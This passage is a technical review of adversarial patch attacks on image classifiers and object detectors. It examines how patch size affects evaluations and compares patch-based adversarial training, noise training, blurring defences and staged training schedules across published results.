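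Enlarging a patch sometimes helps the attacker. Shao (2023), in *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch*, stretched a 70×70 patch to 112×112 by interpolation, from about 10% to 25% of the image. Its success rate against an ordinary ResNet-50 rose from 74.2% to 88.4%, although stretched patches were weaker than ones optimised at the same size. They may be weaker because stretching smooths fine texture, since a slight blur cut the original patch's success rate to 10.1%. Other patches stop working after a small change in scale. In an example from *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size completely removed its effect on the detector.

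Larger patches also reach the detector with more pixels, which further complicates the comparison. Zhang and colleagues used a 300×300 pattern at every size, which keeps the number of optimised values constant, but the detector doesn't receive all of them. If a person's bounding box has a diagonal of 300 pixels, the smallest patch in their test appears at 60×60 pixels and the largest at 90×90, which is 2.25 times as many pixels. A tester could isolate the effect of area by building the large patch from proportionally larger blocks of uniform colour, but this would underestimate the practical threat, because an attacker can print fine detail on a large patch.

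### Universal patches, chosen targets and chance

Rao and colleagues also attacked their most robust CIFAR-10 model with a universal patch aimed at one class. The model's error was 9.1%, almost the same as its 8.8% error on clean images, but image-specific patches raised it to 45.1%. For the patch-trained YOLOF traffic-sign detector in *REAP*, the attack success rate rose from 17.7% with one patch per class of sign to 28.2% with one per sign. All existing tests of patch-trained classifiers on patches larger than those used in training use universal patches, so they probably overstate accuracy.

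Targeted attacks, which aim for a particular class, are harder than untargeted ones, especially with a small patch, as in the ResNet results from *Seeing Isn't Believing*. Their success curves therefore start lower and rise more steeply with patch size.

Wu and colleagues' size tests used universal, targeted, randomly placed patches, and each of these three choices weakens the attack. On ordinary classifiers, random placement and targeting weakened it most when the patch was small. If the same is true of patch-trained models, a stronger attack would make the face classifiers' accuracy start falling at smaller patch sizes, and the collapse at larger sizes might look less sudden.

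Chance adds uncertainty to all these measurements. For a measured accuracy $p$ on $N$ independent images, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. At 50% accuracy, this is 1.6 points with 1,000 images and would be 18 points with eight, the number that *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) used to compare patch sizes on a detector. The formula accounts only for the choice of test images. When Jiang repeated one test of 50 robot episodes with the same seeds, the success rate shifted by 8 points. For the smallest patch on the patch-trained YOLOF, *REAP* reports a success rate of 12.7% in one table and 17.7% in another, for what appears to be the same attack.

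Running the attack from more starting points doesn't measure this uncertainty, because the tester keeps only the most damaging attempt on each image. Variation between trained models is separate, and measuring it requires retraining the model with different seeds.

### What a convincing size test needs

Recent benchmarks have begun to address some of these problems. Zheng and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations of detector defences for using inconsistent settings and often overlooking patch size. They report each defence's worst result as well as its average. The defences PAD and NutNet had almost the same mean AP50 for people (76.1% and 76.5%), but their worst results were 41.0% and 55.8%.

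The attack in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) provides a useful measure of size because it starts with a small patch on each image and enlarges it until the detector fails. Against YOLO detectors, it had succeeded on 20–30% of images by 40 pixels, 45–50% by 80 pixels and 65–70% at full size. The curve counts cumulative successes, so it can't dip as the patch grows. The size at which the detector fails on an image is also an upper limit on that image's critical patch size.

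A convincing test of a patch-trained classifier would combine these ideas with the following controls:

1. Test the same trained model at its training size, at one smaller size and at several larger ones, with closely spaced sizes wherever accuracy falls quickly.
2. Use untargeted, image-specific patches for the main curve. Universal patches can provide a second curve for attackers who must print one patch in advance.
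3. Optimise the patch against the trained model at every size and search for the best location.
4. Increase the steps, step size and number of starts separately at each size until accuracy stops falling, and continue well past the first plateau. Automatic step-size methods can help: *PatchZero* (2022) adapts one of them, AutoPGD, to patches and notes that it is more effective than ordinary PGD for the same budget.
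5. Start some of the larger attacks from successful smaller patches, and count an image as lost at every size above the first one that works.
6. Measure occlusion with a neutral patch of the same size in the same place, as *Suppress with a Patch* does with white patches.
7. Run the same attack on an ordinary model and on one trained at the larger size with equal effort. The second comparison shows how much of the loss comes from the mismatch between training and test sizes.
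8. Train each model several times, use the same test images throughout, and report the spread.

The attacks would be computationally feasible on small images. The full evaluation by Rao and colleagues uses 6,000 optimisation steps per image, which requires 30,000 forward passes with a complete location search. Running it at six patch sizes on 1,000 images would take 180 million passes for each trained model. Kimhi and colleagues ran about 110 million passes on a much larger network.

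## Does training with larger patches, or with added noise over the whole image, help?

Larger training patches have helped detectors little, and very large ones have made detectors less robust even to small patches. Adding faint noise over the whole image during training helps more, but that benefit can disappear when the test patch grows. Most of the evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who appear to be the only researchers to have retrained a detector with patches of several sizes. Their method, PBCAT (Patch-Based Composite Adversarial Training), combines patches with noise.

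### How PBCAT makes its training images

Whereas Rao and colleagues replace the pixels under the patch, PBCAT adds a limited change to them. If $\delta_p$ is the patch perturbation, $M$ the mask and $\delta_g$ the noise, the training image is

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \delta_p \odot M + \delta_g, \qquad |\delta_p| \le \tfrac{64}{255}, \quad |\delta_g| \le \tfrac{4}{255}$$

The noise covers every pixel and is too faint to notice. The patch is visible, but it can change a pixel's value by at most 64 on the 0–255 scale.

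The main experiments use Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image before other parts locate and classify the objects. Li and colleagues train it on 118,287 COCO images containing 80 kinds of object. For each batch of images, training proceeds as follows:

1. Give each object's box a 50% chance of receiving a patch. Choose a random centre, usually near the middle of the box, and mark out a square with an edge of 0.28 box diagonals.
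2. Run the detector on the images with the current patches and noise. A single backward pass gives the gradient of the loss for both the detector's weights and the image's pixels.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss.
4. Move each noise value by 4/255 and each patch value by 8/255 in the direction that raises the loss, then clip them to their limits.
5. Divide each square into an 8×8 grid of sub-patches and average the size of the gradient in each one. Keep the 32 sub-patches with the highest averages and leave the other 32 without a patch perturbation.
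6. Add the new patches and noise to the images and return to the second step. After eight rounds, go on to the next batch.

Ordinary adversarial training runs several passes to build the attack before each weight update. PBCAT uses FreeAT, which updates the attack and the weights from the same pass. Its 48 training epochs therefore amount to six visits to each image, with eight of these joint updates per visit. Eight steps of 8/255 are just enough to move a patch value from zero to its limit.

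Li and colleagues argue that the earlier classifier methods would be too slow for detectors. By their count, the method of Rao and colleagues would need $n \times k \times (1 + t)$ passes for an image with $n$ objects, $k$ optimisation steps and $t$ trial positions. With five objects, 25 steps and four positions, that is 625 passes, compared with one per round for PBCAT. They assume that each object's patch needs separate passes, but one backward pass gives the gradients for every patch in the image, so optimising the patches together would avoid many of the passes. PBCAT took 44 hours to train on eight GPUs, compared with 34 hours for training on noise alone.

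### Training on three patch sizes

Li and colleagues tested how well the trained detectors found people under three attacks, each optimised against the detector being tested. AdvPatch is the square patch of Thys and colleagues, which covers 10% of a bounding box that is twice as tall as it is wide. AdvTexture is a repeating pattern that covers a person's clothes, and AdvCaT is a clothing pattern in camouflage colours. For the two clothing attacks, the test images showed a computer model of a person in front of 130 photographic backgrounds.

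The size experiment varied the side length of the training square and divided each square into 16 sub-patches instead of 64. The table gives AP50, with areas for a box twice as tall as it is wide.

| Edge of training square | Area of square | Area perturbed | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 diagonals | 20% | 10% | 78.3% | 50.8% | 46.2% |
| 0.42 diagonals | 45% | 22.5% | 80.4% | 49.1% | 38.5% |
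| 0.57 diagonals | 80% | 40% | 63.4% | 24.6% | 43.6% |

Increasing the area perturbed in training from 10% to 22.5% raised AP50 against AdvPatch by 2 points and lowered it against AdvCaT by almost 8. At 40%, the detector did much worse against both AdvPatch and AdvTexture. As the perturbed area grew, scores against the clothing patterns fell for AdvTexture and showed no consistent trend for AdvCaT, which suggests that training with large patches did not prepare the detector for large attacks.

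The 40% figure is an upper limit. The largest square is about 1.27 times as wide as the box, so at least a fifth of it falls on the background or neighbouring objects.

Li and colleagues call the result "training collapse", meaning slow convergence and poor robustness, but the term is too strong for these scores. The detector trained with the largest square still had an AP50 of 63.4% against AdvPatch, compared with 37.3% for an undefended detector, and 43.6% against AdvCaT, compared with 0.3%.

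The experiment also lacks the most direct test, attacking all three detectors with square patches that cover 22.5% and 40% of the box. Clothing patterns differ from square patches in shape as well as size, so these results can't rule out that the detector trained at 22.5% resists a 22.5% patch far better than the one trained at 10%.

### Why larger training patches might do harm

Li and colleagues guess at two causes. The network may have too little capacity to learn the harder task, and a large unrestricted patch may destroy the information about the whole object. But the patches in this experiment were restricted to changing each pixel by at most 64 levels out of 255.

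Even with a limit of 64 levels, the perturbation can erase the difference between two neighbouring areas up to 128 levels apart, by lightening the darker one and darkening the lighter one. Fabric texture and many outlines could disappear this way, though a black coat against snow would remain visible. Destroyed information is therefore a possible cause, but a weaker one than if the patches replaced the pixels completely.

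Another group's results also count against it. Chiang and colleagues' person detector learned its task well even though its training patches replaced about a third of a tall bounding box. But its task was easier because it had only one class of object to detect instead of 80, and it may have used the patches as clues.

The evidence that fits this explanation least well comes from two other experiments by Li and colleagues. They kept the square at 0.28 diagonals in both, changing the number of sub-patches in one and the share of sub-patches they kept in the other.

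| Sub-patches | Share kept | Area perturbed | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50% | 10% | 78.3% | 50.8% | 46.2% |
| 64 | 50% | 10% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |
| One per pixel | 50% | 10% | 67.4% | 20.4% | 59.4% |
| 64 | 30% | 6% | 51.3% | 43.7% | 52.6% |
| 64 | 70% | 14% | 63.0% | 19.0% | 43.7% |

Keeping 70% of the sub-patches raised the perturbed area from 10% to only 14% of the box, yet AP50 fell by 15 points against AdvPatch and by 41 points against AdvTexture. The detector was about as weak as the one trained with the largest square, which perturbed up to 40%. The detector trained at 22.5% in the size experiment showed no such fall. If lost information were the main problem, perturbing 14% of the box should do less harm than perturbing 22.5%.

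The size experiment changed the size of the sub-patches as well as the total area. Every square had 16 sub-patches, so doubling the edge of the square doubles the edge of each sub-patch. Going from 64 sub-patches to 16 in a square of fixed size also doubles their edges, and this lowered performance by about 10 points against each clothing pattern. Larger sub-patches could therefore explain part of the 26-point fall against AdvTexture, but not the fall against AdvPatch, where 16 sub-patches did as well as 64. Using 64 sub-patches in the largest square would have kept them the same size as in the smallest one.

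Another possibility is that the scores vary a lot between training runs. Li and colleagues give one figure for each setting and mention no repeat runs, so it is unclear whether keeping 70% of the sub-patches does more harm than perturbing more than twice the area.

The results may seem to contradict the nesting argument, according to which a larger patch can do everything a smaller one can. Let $V_s(w)$ be the average loss of a detector with weights $w$ against the worst perturbations that a training square with edge $s$ allows. In this experiment, the largest square has twice the edge of the smallest, so four of its 16 sub-patches can cover the smallest square completely. It may perturb eight. The attacker can therefore reproduce any perturbation from the smallest square inside the largest one, which gives

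$$V_{0.28}(w) \le V_{0.57}(w)$$

for any weights $w$. Training that achieved a low loss against the largest square would have achieved a low loss against the smallest one too. Nesting doesn't say that training can achieve this. The optimisation may have failed to find suitable weights, or a network of this size may not have any. The slow convergence that Li and colleagues report fits either explanation.

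The inequality doesn't cover the tests, because AdvPatch replaces pixels and can change them by more than 64 levels. It does show that resisting large perturbations and resisting small ones of the same strength are compatible goals. Training a bigger network for longer at 0.57 diagonals would help separate the possible causes. If the loss against the training patches remained high, lost information would become a more likely explanation. Training a detector on small patches first might also avoid the problem, but that schedule was not tested here.

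### What the noise and the patches contribute

Li and colleagues also trained detectors with parts of PBCAT removed. The next table adds their undefended detector and one trained with noise alone. All rows give AP50 for Faster R-CNN.

| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Square patches only | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Noise only | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
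| Square patches and noise | 72.8% | 24.9% | 19.5% |
| Random half of sub-patches and noise | 59.0% | 14.2% | 47.0% |
| Half with largest gradients and noise (PBCAT) | 77.6% | 60.2% or 63.3% | 56.4% |

The paper reports 60.2% for the full method against AdvTexture in its main comparison and 63.3% in its ablation tables. The claimed improvement of 29.7 points over noise alone is based on the 60.2% figure. The difference between the two figures is too small to change any conclusion here.

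Noise makes the greatest difference against square patches. Adding it raises AP50 by 37 points with square training patches and by 19 points without them. Training on square patches alone gave no protection, even though AdvPatch is also square. That failure is probably specific to this training recipe, because patch training without noise did protect the traffic-sign detectors in *REAP*. Hingun and colleagues finished optimising each training patch there before they updated the weights, whereas PBCAT updates the weights after every step of the attack.

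Against clothing patterns, the detector trained on noise and square patches did worse than the one trained on noise alone, by 6 points for AdvTexture and 20 for AdvCaT. This would be expected if the detector had specialised to square patches. Choosing the sub-patches with the largest gradients more than reversed the loss, but it isn't clear why. Scattering the perturbation can't fully explain the improvement, because randomly chosen sub-patches are also scattered, and the detector trained on them had an AP50 of only 14.2% against AdvTexture.

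At first sight it is odd that noise of 4 levels out of 255 should help against a bold printed pattern. A possible explanation starts from how steeply the loss responds to each pixel. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss for pixel value $i$. For small changes, the worst noise with bound $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by about $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, summed over the whole image. A patch that covers the set of pixels $P$ and changes each value by at most $\Delta$ raises it by about

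$$\Delta \sum_{i \in P} |g_i| \;\le\; \Delta \sum_i |g_i|$$

Training on noise reduces the sum over the whole image, while training on small patches reduces it only where those patches fall. Noise training therefore limits the effect of a patch of any size in any position. But this approximation holds only for small changes, and a printed pattern can change a pixel by 200 levels, so noise training may make attacks harder without setting a firm limit on their effect.

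Part of the benefit also depends on the backbone. The noise-only detector, from Li, Chen and Hu's *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023), starts from a backbone that was already adversarially trained on ImageNet. On PASCAL VOC, their recipe raised the AP50 of a noise-trained Faster R-CNN from 19.0% to 32.2% under an attack that slightly perturbs every pixel.

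The backbone may matter even more for AdvTexture. Li and colleagues also tested MTD, an older form of noise training, with an ordinary backbone. It nearly matched the newer method against AdvPatch (54.6%) and came within about 5 points of it against AdvCaT (34.5%), but scored only 1.4% against AdvTexture. The loss function probably doesn't explain the gap, because Li, Chen and Hu found that MTD's loss and the ordinary one gave similar results with the same recipe.

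PBCAT also starts from a robust backbone, and Li and colleagues left out the YOLO detectors because no such backbones were available for them. But a robust backbone isn't enough. If the detector trained only on square patches also started from one, as the standard recipe implies, it lost nearly all of the backbone's protection against clothing patterns during training.

### FCOS and DN-DETR

Li and colleagues repeated the main comparison on FCOS and on DN-DETR, which uses a transformer. The table includes PGDPatch, an image-specific attack that puts a small square on every object in the COCO test images. The square covers 5% of an object's bounding box when the box is twice as tall as it is wide.

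| Detector and training | PGDPatch | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS, undefended | 17.6% | 53.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| FCOS, noise only | 26.7% | 29.9% | 30.1% | 17.7% |
| FCOS, PBCAT | 27.8% | 58.0% | 55.1% | 26.0% |
| DN-DETR, undefended | 7.3% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| DN-DETR, noise only | 32.0% | 23.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| DN-DETR, PBCAT | 32.7% | 56.3% | 16.8% | 56.8% |

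The benefit of training with noise alone varies between detectors. It lowered FCOS's AP50 against AdvPatch by 24 points and gave DN-DETR no protection against clothing patterns. The paper highlights that PBCAT beats noise training by 28 points for FCOS against AdvPatch, but PBCAT beats the undefended FCOS by only 4 points. PBCAT's advantage is much larger against the clothing patterns, although its AP50 is still low, at 16.8% for DN-DETR and 26.0% for FCOS.

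These two detectors also trained on smaller and fainter patches. With an edge of 0.2 diagonals and half of the sub-patches kept, the perturbation covered 5% of a tall box, and its limit was 32 levels instead of 64. AdvPatch covers twice the area perturbed in training, which makes this the closest PBCAT has come to a test with square patches above the training size. Both detectors kept an AP50 above 56%. PGDPatch covers the same 5% as the training perturbation, but it is an image-specific attack on all 80 kinds of object, so comparing its results with AdvPatch's doesn't measure how much accuracy the detectors lost when the area doubled.

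On PGDPatch, PBCAT scored about 1 point higher than noise alone for both detectors. For Faster R-CNN, the appendix gives 37.8% for PBCAT, 30.7% for noise alone and 18.4% for the undefended detector.

PBCAT's high scores don't seem to be due to a weak attack. Patches optimised on one PBCAT detector did less damage to the other two than patches optimised on those detectors directly. For example, the Faster R-CNN scored 80.7% and 83.1% against patches from the other two detectors, compared with 77.6% against its own. If patches from other detectors had done more damage, the direct attack would have missed stronger patches. A longer attack might still lower all of these scores.

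### A larger patch and other tests from 2026

The clearest sign that noise alone doesn't solve the size problem comes from *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory as PBCAT. The researchers used two attacks, AdvPatch and AdvTshirt, a patch that covers a larger area and bends with the fabric of a shirt. They also tested a new defence that blurs areas of unusually strong contrast before the image reaches the detector. The table gives AP50 scores for Faster R-CNN, and all the attacks in it were adaptive.

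| Defence | AdvPatch | AdvTshirt (larger) | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 37.0% | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Noise training | 55.5% | 9.6% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Blurring | 58.8% | 60.2% | 15.9% | 4.7% |
| Blurring and noise training | 88.0% | 62.0% | 70.1% | 54.6% |

Noise training adds 18 points against the smaller patch and less than 1 point against the larger one. The bending fabric may account for some of this difference, and Zhang, Chang and colleagues don't give the two patches' areas, so the gain can't be plotted against area. A noise-trained FCOS also scored lower against the larger patch (7.2%, down from 30.5%), but a noise-trained YOLOv8, which they built with a ResNet-50 backbone, scored slightly higher (43.5%, up from 38.3%).

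The Faster R-CNN scores for noise training are within 1.5 points of those in the PBCAT paper. Both groups used the same trained detector, published by Li, Chen and Hu, so repeating the attack on that detector gives similar results. How much the scores would change if someone retrained the detector remains unknown.

The blurring defence measures contrast at several scales with a wavelet transform, which splits an image into coarse and fine detail. Zhang, Chang and colleagues found that patterns optimised against a noise-trained detector had much stronger contrast than ordinary image areas at every scale they measured. This supports the idea that noise training forces attackers to make larger pixel changes. The stronger contrast also makes the patterns easier to find and blur, which may be why combining noise training with blurring works much better against AdvPatch and AdvTexture than either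 does alone.

Their argument that the two defences cover each other's gaps is incomplete. They prove that small pixel changes produce only small wavelet values, but the argument needs the converse, that small wavelet values imply small pixel changes. The converse is false because a broad area of even colour has no fine detail, and so has small wavelet values, however much it differs from the original image. A smooth pattern might therefore escape blurring and still be too strong for the noise-trained detector. However, they tested an attack that penalises large wavelet values, and AP50 against AdvPatch remained at 88.0%.

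PBCAT scored 77.6%, 60.2% and 56.4% against AdvPatch, AdvTexture and AdvCaT. Blurring with noise training appears to score about 10 points higher against the first two attacks and slightly lower against the third, but nobody seems to have tested the two defences side by side. No published study appears to have tested PBCAT against AdvTshirt or the stronger clothing attack of Zhang and colleagues. Li and colleagues have released their code, so others could run these tests.

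The only physical evidence for PBCAT is four videos of people wearing adversarial clothes indoors and outdoors. Li and colleagues report that the trained detector found the wearers in most frames, but give no figures. The demonstration video compares PBCAT with an undefended detector, so it can't show whether PBCAT improves on noise training. There may be little room for improvement on clothes of this kind. Zhang, Chang and colleagues tested noise training alone on the same two types of pattern, with 192 frames of each, and it scored 99.0% on AdvTexture and 100% on AdvCaT. However, the attackers had designed those clothes for an undefended Faster R-CNN, and clothes designed for the PBCAT detector would be a harder test.

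Detectors trained on adversarial patches can remain vulnerable to newly optimised ones, a problem that patch size alone doesn't explain. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) describes training YOLOv10 in several rounds, each of which optimised new patches against the latest detector and then trained the detector on them. Detectors from later rounds were more robust, but patches from even later rounds still lowered their accuracy.

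## Does training with mixed or gradually increasing sizes help?

No published study appears to have compared training on mixed or gradually increasing patch sizes with training on a single size, so it is unclear whether either helps. The few models trained on a range of sizes still did badly when attacked with large patches optimised for them. The closest evidence on gradual increases comes from noise over the whole image, where raising the noise limit in stages worked after training directly at a high limit had failed.

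### Three training objectives

Suppose a developer wants a model to resist patches of widths $s_1 < s_2 < \dots < s_k$. As before, let $V_s(w)$ be the average loss of a model with weights $w$ against the worst patch of width $s$.

One option is to draw a size at random for each training image, choosing $s_j$ with probability $p_j$. Over many images, this minimises the average

$$J_{\text{avg}}(w) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \, V_{s_j}(w)$$

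Another is to optimise a patch of every size for each image and train on whichever gives the highest loss. With $\mathcal{A}_s(x)$ again standing for all the images an attacker can make from $x$ with a patch of width $s$, the objective is

$$J_{\text{max}}(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{j}\; \max_{\tilde{x} \in \mathcal{A}_{s_j}(x)} L\big(f(\tilde{x}; w), y\big)\right]$$

A schedule, or curriculum, trains at size $s_1$, then continues from the resulting weights at $s_2$, and so on up to the largest size, $s_k$. Its last stage minimises $V_{s_k}(w)$, as training at $s_k$ from the start would, and differs only in its starting weights.

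*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proposed the average and worst-case objectives for combining different kinds of attack, such as faint noise and small rotations. The averaging method trains on every attack for every image. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) describes a variant that needs less computation because it picks one attack at random.

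Compute requirements differ widely. The table's figures are for five patch sizes and 25 optimisation steps per patch, with each step and each weight update counted as one forward and backward pass through the network.

| Training | Passes per image |
|---|---|
| One size only | 26 |
| One size drawn at random | 26 |
| All five sizes, averaged | 130 |
| Worst of five sizes | 126, plus five forward passes to compare losses |
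| Schedule of five stages | 26 per visit, with up to five times as many visits |

For square patches that the attacker can place freely and optimise for each image, the worst-case objective in principle adds nothing to training at the largest size alone. By the nesting argument, a perfect attack would always find the highest loss at the largest size, so $J_{\text{max}}(w) = V_{s_k}(w)$. Real attacks are imperfect, however, and may find a more damaging patch when searching at a small size than at a large one. Training on the worst of several sizes then has the effect of training against a more thorough attack at the largest size.

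A single attack covering several patch sizes might achieve the same result as a separate attack for each size, with less computation. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) combines several kinds of noise into one attack in this way. The equivalent for patches would be to optimise a small patch, enlarge it while keeping its existing pixels, and continue optimising.

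Nesting also limits how far earlier research applies to patch size. Tramèr and Boneh found that models trained on several kinds of attack usually made 5–10% more errors than models trained on each kind alone. They also proved that, in a simple classification task, resisting one kind of perturbation can make a model vulnerable to another, but this can't happen with nested patches. A model trained only on large patches may still lose some accuracy on clean images and against small patches, which is the main reason to consider averaging over patch sizes.

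### Why an average can neglect the largest patch

A model can have a good average score across patch sizes and still perform very poorly at the largest size. In this invented example, a developer compares two models by their average robust test error over five equally weighted patch sizes.

| Model | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 5% | 6% | 10% | 75% | 20% |
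| B | 16% | 18% | 20% | 24% | 32% | 22% |

The average favours model A, although an attacker with a 25% patch would defeat it on three-quarters of the images.

An image's critical patch size, $c$, is the smallest patch width that can fool the model on that image. Suppose the developer draws training patch widths uniformly from 1 to $S$ pixels, and every width from $c$ up can fool the model. The model then fails at $S - c + 1$ of the $S$ widths, so raising $c$ by one pixel lowers the average error for that image by $1/S$, whether $c$ rises from 3 to 4 or from 20 to 21. If small patches are easier to resist, training can reduce the average most quickly by improving on those. Training only at width $S$ doesn't reduce the error for an image until $c$ exceeds $S$.

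In practice, training uses cross-entropy loss rather than an error count, so large patches still strongly affect the average loss if they cause confident mistakes. A developer can also sample large sizes more often, though sampling only the largest size would be single-size training.

How the developer samples patch sizes affects how much weight each size gets in training. If patches range from 1 to 25% of the image, sampling uniformly by area makes 21% of them cover more than a fifth of the image, compared with 13% when sampling uniformly by edge length.

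*Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) reports that worst-case training slightly outperformed averaging across types of noise, but that neither objective was always best, especially when one attack was much stronger than the other. Patches covering 1% and 25% of an image differ greatly in strength, so the choice of objective could matter a lot.

### Classifiers and detectors trained on a range of sizes

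*Vax-a-Net* trains classifiers on circular patches scaled at random to between 1 and 25% of the image. Gittings and colleagues say only that the distribution of scales is fixed. Their generator produces a patch in under a second, whereas earlier attacks took minutes, and defending a network takes two to three hours on one GPU. Varying the patch size adds almost no time because the generator always makes a 64×64-pixel pattern, which the training code then resizes.

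The accuracy of these classifiers fell by 26 to 28 percentage points as the test patch grew from 10% to 25% of the image. They predicted the attacker's chosen class for 0.4–5.3% of images at the smaller size and 18.0–38.5% at the larger one. Without the defence, the larger patches caused that prediction for at least 94.9% of images.

Occlusion explains only part of the weakness at 25%. Gittings and colleagues attacked the trained classifiers with two sets of patches of the same sizes, one optimised on the undefended networks and the other on the trained networks. Accuracy was lower with the second set, by 14 to 23 points at the 10% size and 29 to 35 points at the 25% size. The content of large patches therefore did more damage than the content of small ones, even though training had included both sizes.

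This may be because training on an average neglected the largest patches, but there are other possible reasons. Large patches may be harder to resist. The generator may also have made poor large patches, because a 64×64 pattern must be stretched to roughly twice its width to cover a quarter of a 224×224 image. The attacks used in testing could have found finer patterns that the classifiers had not been trained on at that size.

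Gittings and colleagues didn't train a classifier on a single patch size for comparison, so the scores at 10% and 25% can't show whether a mixture works better than training on 25% patches alone.

*Defending Object Detection Networks Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse, 2021) applied the same idea to detectors. Here the attacker wants the detector to report an object that isn't there. The patches covered between 5 and 25% of the image in both training and testing. The table gives mean average precision on COCO for ten object classes, under an attack that optimises the patch's pixels directly.

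| Detector and backbone | Undefended | Trained, old patches | Trained, new patches | Trained, noise patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 3.9% | 33.1% | 5.6% | 36.4% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 | 4.5% | 36.6% | 7.3% | 38.9% |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 3.5% | 30.9% | 4.4% | 33.9% |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 4.0% | 28.3% | 7.9% | 37.1% |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 | 4.4% | 40.6% | 14.9% | 40.4% |

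Old patches were optimised on the undefended detector, and new patches on the trained one. The noise patches contain random pixels and control for occlusion. Most of the trained detectors did almost as well against old patches as against noise, but new patches reduced four of the five to below 8%. Occlusion can't explain the drop, since the noise patches cover just as much of the image.

Gittings and colleagues suggest that the generator didn't produce enough different attacks, perhaps because of too little training or a poor choice of optimiser. They didn't report results by patch size or train a detector on a single size. Training on a mixture of sizes wasn't enough to protect these detectors even from patches within their training range, so we can learn little from the experiment about how well training carries over to larger ones.

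### The cost of making varied patches

*IPG* argues that a detector needs training patches of different sizes and shapes, because otherwise it may resist only the kinds it has seen. The paper focuses mainly on how long these patches take to make. An ordinary universal patch took 49.4 hours to optimise on one graphics processor.

Incremental Patch Generation, the method after which the paper is named, reduces the time by producing a series of patches in one run:

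1. Pick a random subset of the available images, giving each image the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Optimise a patch on this subset for 200 epochs, lowering the learning rate along the way.
3. Save the patch, pick a new subset and reset the learning rate.
4. Continue optimising from the saved patch, and repeat.

With subsets of about 550 images, the new method produced 25 patches in 112.55 hours, or 4.5 hours each. Their average attack success rate was 60.0%, compared with 66.9% for the ordinary patch. At these speeds, making 25 patches at each of five sizes would take about 23 days with the new method and more than eight months with the old one.

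Although the paper argues for variety, the only size range it gives is 25 to 30% of the image. If this means area, the largest patch is only about 10% wider than the smallest. Its experiments include no detector trained on a single size and no test on substantially larger patches.

Training with pre-made patches may also give little protection against new ones. Training a YOLOv5 detector with 50 pre-made patches reduced their success rate from 62.1% to 16.2%. But new patches, made by running the attack again on the trained detector, succeeded 58.8% of the time, about 3 points less than before training.

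Even the 16.2% figure may not reflect real resistance. The trained detector had a mean average precision of 46.8% on clean images but about 75% on images with patches of random noise. Noise can't make objects easier to see, so the detector may have learned to treat a patch as a sign of an object, as Chiang and colleagues suspected of theirs. Alternatively, the test with patches may have used images from the training set.

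Reusing patches saves training time. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection* (2022), adding patches from a pre-made pool took about as long as ordinary training, while training with five new attack steps per image took five times as long as ordinary training. A pool could contain many patch sizes, but the *IPG* results suggest that the detector may learn to handle little beyond the patches in that pool.

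Patch variety in general seems useful. Zheng and colleagues report that their dataset of 94 types of patch can improve existing defences by 15.09% in AP50. The patches differ in more than size, so the improvement doesn't show what mixing sizes alone would achieve.

### Increasing the attack in stages

No one appears to have published a schedule that enlarges the patch during training. Wu and colleagues trained a model in stages with ℓ∞ perturbations, adapting a 2018 method by Cai and colleagues. This is only an analogy for patch training, because an ℓ∞ attacker changes every pixel slightly instead of replacing all the pixels in one area.

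Training directly with a bound of ε = 16 made no progress. Wu and colleagues then trained at ε = 4, doubled the bound to 8 and continued from the same weights, and doubled it twice more, to 16 and then 32. The table shows accuracy under 20-step attacks.

| Final training bound | Faces, clean | Faces, ε = 4 | Faces, ε = 16 | Signs, clean | Signs, ε = 4 | Signs, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
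| None | 98.9% | 1.7% | 0% | 98.7% | 61.6% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 85.7% | 5.1% | 99.1% | 91.9% | 12.0% |
| 8 | 96.2% | 88.9% | 9.6% | 98.7% | 93.6% | 28.1% |
| 16 | 90.6% | 83.8% | 36.0% | 97.0% | 92.5% | 54.0% |
| 32 | 80.9% | 74.0% | 43.6% | 65.6% | 50.8% | 36.5% |

The face model trained only to ε = 4 loses nearly all its accuracy when the attacker uses ε = 16. Continuing training to ε = 16 raises accuracy at that bound to 36.0% but lowers clean accuracy by almost 7 points. On traffic signs, however, the final doubling to ε = 32 lowered accuracy at every bound tested, including on clean images.

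Another comparison suggests that the stages matter. At ε = 8, direct training did work on faces, but in one set of tests the model scored only 66.5% on clean images, compared with 96.8% for the staged model. Some of this gap may have another cause, because the staged model also scored higher at ε = 4 (97.9% against 92.3%), when it had completed only its first stage, which should be the same as direct training. Staged models also trained for longer. If every stage lasted the full 30 epochs, the model trained to ε = 16 had 90 epochs, while the direct attempt had 30.

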